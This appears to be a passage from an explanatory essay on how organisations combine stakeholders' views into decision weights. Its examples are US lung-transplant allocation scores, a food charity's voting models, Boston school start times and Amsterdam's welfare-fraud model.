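Each voter's first two numbers multiply to give the third, but the medians don't, because 200 × 2 is 400 and the third median is 300. Suppose a project would clear one acre and avoid 350 bags of trash. Officials who compare forest with trash directly will approve it, since they treat an acre as being as bad as 300 bags, but those who convert through gasoline will get 400 bags and reject it. A lender could run into the same problem if it asked separately how many refusals are as bad as one default and how many dollars each is worth.

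One solution is to choose all the rates together. In a later paper, *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues study rules that pick the consistent set of rates closest to everyone's answers. They favour measuring closeness on a logarithmic scale, where 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400. On that scale, the result is the same whether people answer in bags per gallon or gallons per bag. In the example above, 200, 2 and 400 is one of the closest sets, but others are equally close, so consistency alone does not determine which rates to use.

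Splitting a question into parts can also change the answer. Suppose three directors value an extra loan partly for its benefit to the borrower and partly for its benefit to the neighbourhood.

| | Borrower | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Director 2 | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Director 3 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Median | $20 | $20 | $60 |

The bonus is $60 if the chair asks for a total, but $40 if the chair asks about each benefit and adds the medians. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with the same structure and point out that whoever decides how to break up a question can strongly influence the result.

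### Voting, bargaining and deliberation

A majority vote among the five advisers would also produce the median if each prefers a bonus closer to their own figure. The investor, manager and customer would choose $30 over $40, and the customer, debt adviser and organiser would choose $30 over $20. When people vote on several weights at once, the majority cycles mentioned earlier can occur, and the result can then depend on the order of the votes.

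In bargaining, people can trade concessions, but what they get depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose a community group can block the lender's new branch, and will drop its opposition in return for more loans. The economist John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Here the group's gain is the number of extra loans, and the lender's is the value of the branch minus the cost of those loans. On the lending figures used earlier, a branch worth $15,000 leads to 200 loans and an implied bonus of $50, while a branch worth $5,400 leads to 120 loans and a bonus of $30. In the second case the group has less to threaten the lender with, which is a poor reason for its neighbourhood to get fewer loans when nobody's view of what a loan is worth has changed.

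Deliberation can change people's minds about tradeoffs as well as facts such as default rates. If the organiser wants $100 because her neighbours have no other lender, her reasons may persuade the investor to offer more. But people can understand each other and still disagree, so a group that deliberates usually needs a vote at the end. Conitzer and colleagues suggest one way to combine deliberation and voting, in which experts teach the voters the relevant facts but only the voters set the rate.

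### How American lungs got their weights

The United States used a mix of these methods to decide who gets donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), supervises it. The old rules sorted patients into 36 classes, partly by distance, so someone 249 nautical miles from the donor could rank ahead of a much sicker person at 251. Analysts inferred from these rules a weight for distance that nobody had set. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, report that distance made up 81% of the implied score for lungs from adult donors, and medical priority only 10%.

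The new system, which began in March 2023, gives each patient a score out of 100. To help set the weights, OPTN invited patients, families, professionals and the public to compare the factors two at a time, and 196 people responded. The table shows their weights, the ones OPTN adopted and a later revision.

| Factor | Respondents | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | about 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
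| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | about 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | about 12% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | unclear | 15% | 14.2% |
| Efficient placement, mainly a short distance | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The weight respondents gave to hard-to-match patients is unclear because the briefing's figures conflict. Miller and Alcorn put it at about 40% in one passage, but the other answers already add up to 92%.

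OPTN's lung committee followed the respondents on most factors. It gave past donors less than half the weight respondents wanted, because such patients are extremely rare and any extra weight would have to come from another factor. It also had simulations of what different weights would do. These are the results when urgency and later survival count equally:

| Weight on efficient placement | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance in nautical miles |
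|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 |
| 10% | 260 | 353 |
| 15% | 269 | 283 |
| 20% | 280 | 236 |

Raising the weight from 10% to 15% would have shortened the median distance by 70 nautical miles, but with nine more deaths. The committee chose 10%. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival would have reduced deaths on the waiting list to 231, but the committee kept the two weights equal because that gave the best combined survival before and after transplant.

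OPTN then asked for public comment in August and September 2021. Some people wanted less weight on survival after a transplant, which is harder to predict, and others wanted more weight for past donors. The committee answered these objections but kept its proposed weights. It is hard to tell how much the public affected the outcome, since the simulations also supported a much lower weight on distance.

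*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of research on the new system, found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in early results, with no loss of short-term survival. Patients with blood type O or many antibodies still have worse access than others.

Soon after the system began, the transplant rate for patients with blood type O unexpectedly fell, and in September 2023 OPTN raised their points. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, an employee of one of the network's member institutions, traced the fall to the loss of an old priority for identical blood types, whose importance the simulations had underestimated. OPTN kept the weight on blood type at 5% but changed how blood types are converted into points, using a scale that survey respondents had never seen.

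### An emergency change to the weights

In October 2025 HRSA reported that more organs had gone to patients out of ranked order since the new system began. The organisations that recover organs may skip down a list when it includes many distant hospitals, because each offer takes time. HRSA wanted shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list.

The two sides started from different constraints, and neither constraint allowed a tradeoff. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that the lung committee's chair would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list, while HRSA's representative said the purpose of the change was to comply with federal transplant law.

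On 17 November, all twelve committee members who voted chose to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. Some pointed out that skipping had already become less common without any change to the rules. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose a 15% weight on efficient placement with a new distance scale, and three abstained (OPTN, 2025). Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt that option as an emergency measure (board minutes, OPTN, 2025), so the committee had supplied the details of a policy it opposed.

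The board took the extra five points from every other factor in proportion, which sounds like a modest adjustment. But the new scale matters more than the new weight. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) give these points for distance:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 400 nautical miles away | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| Hospital 1,000 nautical miles away | 7.18 | 3.75 |
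| Difference | 1.25 | 9.00 |

The weight rose by half, but the penalty for those 600 nautical miles rose about sevenfold. The penalty used to equal 5% of the points available for urgency and now equals 38%. A patient or board member who looked only at the weights would miss most of the change.

The committee had seen simulations of this option, which showed journeys about 100 nautical miles shorter and a slight rise in deaths that could have been due to chance. Short patients, who already wait longer and are more often women, might lose a little more access. RT Magazine reports that researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University also modelled the amendment and found that it affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients, with greater harm to those who are hard to match.

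OPTN (2026) opened public comment on 20 May 2026, after the new weights had taken effect on 7 May. A patient group, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), had already complained that the board acted without engaging patients. Sinha argued that the change was not an emergency, because it could wait six months. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme warned that older patients with scarred lungs, who already score poorly on later survival, would now also lose offers from distant donors.

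By the final weeks of the comment period, nearly 350 people had objected through a platform run by the Lung Transplant Foundation. The platform offered a one-minute template, so the number is better evidence of organisation than of independent judgements. The clinicians' objections still deserve an answer, whatever their number. The board's agenda for 20 August listed no vote on the weights (OPTN, 2026).

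### Stakeholders' models that vote

In the lung system, a committee decided how people's answers would affect the final weights. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to give the answers a more direct effect. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. For each donation, a staff member had to choose a recipient, weighing a short drive for the volunteer against the needs of different neighbourhoods.

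The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty, access to food and how recently they had received a donation. Software then modelled each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever represented them better, the model or the rules.

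When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a recipient earns more points the higher a model places it. With ten recipients, first place earns nine points and last place earns none. Because points depend only on rank, nobody can give a favourite extra points, although a person could still train a model to rank a strong rival last. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share.

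In tests on past donations, the combined system sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without lengthening the volunteers' journeys. Taking part also made people more aware of how the charity allocated food, and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These results came from a small group and a charity whose stakeholders broadly share its aims. Investors and loan applicants have less in common, and their models might simply outvote one another.

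### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools stagger their hours so that one bus can serve several schools. In 2017 the district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find better start times. The aims included later starts for teenagers, who tend to need the morning sleep, earlier finishes for young children, and lower transport costs. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the method in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*.

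The district had surveyed parents and staff, whose preferences varied widely even within a single school. That December the school committee unanimously approved the general priorities, and the district then published a start time for each school. Under this schedule, more than nine in ten high-school students would have started at 8 a.m. or later, up from roughly a quarter. But most schools would have had to change their hours, and some primary schools would have started as early as 7:15.

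Parents protested at once. Many would have had to rearrange jobs and childcare to pick up a young child in the early afternoon, and civil rights groups warned that this would be hardest for low-income families. The district withdrew the plan within about two weeks.

Kade Crockford and Joi Ito defended the software in a *Boston Globe* article, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked*. They argued that the existing timetable favoured whiter and wealthier schools and that the new one would have shared the convenient hours more evenly. If so, the protest preserved an unequal arrangement. But it also showed that the objective had accounted poorly for disruption. Moving a school's start time by two hours disrupts a family far more than moving it by twenty minutes, even if many parents would have chosen the new time from scratch. Families had expressed views on start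 times in general, but saw what those views meant for their own child only after the committee had voted.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam took more precautions with software meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that staff could investigate them. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

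The developers wanted to catch more faulty applications while spreading wrongful suspicion evenly across groups. They chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and left out nationality and gender. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds too often. After the developers reweighted the past cases in the training data, this bias largely disappeared in their tests.

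The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the whole project, and its members questioned why the city was treating applicants as suspects. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

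The pilot was useful because it exposed these faults before the city relied on the model more widely. The developers had corrected a disparity in old data, but the correction did not hold for new applicants. A lender that adjusts its training data in the same way should expect to check its approvals again once the model is in use. The council objected to the purpose of the system, so the developers could not have answered it by adjusting the weights, even if the model's mistakes had been spread evenly.

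### Participation without power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate while keeping control of it. They contrast brief consultation with lasting relationships in which the people affected share power. A simple way to distinguish them is to see what the organisation does when participants say no.

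Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot even though the Participation Council opposed it. The city stopped the pilot because of poor results, and might have expanded it over the council's objections if the results had been better. The emergency change to the lung weights fits the criticism even more closely, because the board overruled its own specialists and consulted patients only after the policy was in force.

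The food charity gave its participants more influence, since their models produced the rankings. But the charity could still drop the system, and the researchers had chosen which facts about a recipient the models could consider. Boston's parents had the most power, and they got it by protesting, not through the survey. Protest favours people with the time and confidence to take part. Students who would have gained an extra hour of sleep had less reason to organise, because they were losing nothing they already had.

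Consulting people who have no power over a decision can still help those it goes against. The lung committee's recorded vote became one of the main arguments against the board's decision, and patients could cite it only because OPTN had asked the committee and published the minutes. Critics of a lender that consulted no one would have no such record.

The resolution also limits the board's own power. The new lung weights expire twelve months after taking effect unless the board completes the public comment process and votes to adopt, amend or replace them. A lender could attach the same condition to a bonus its advisers opposed, so that the bonus would end unless the lender justified it again.
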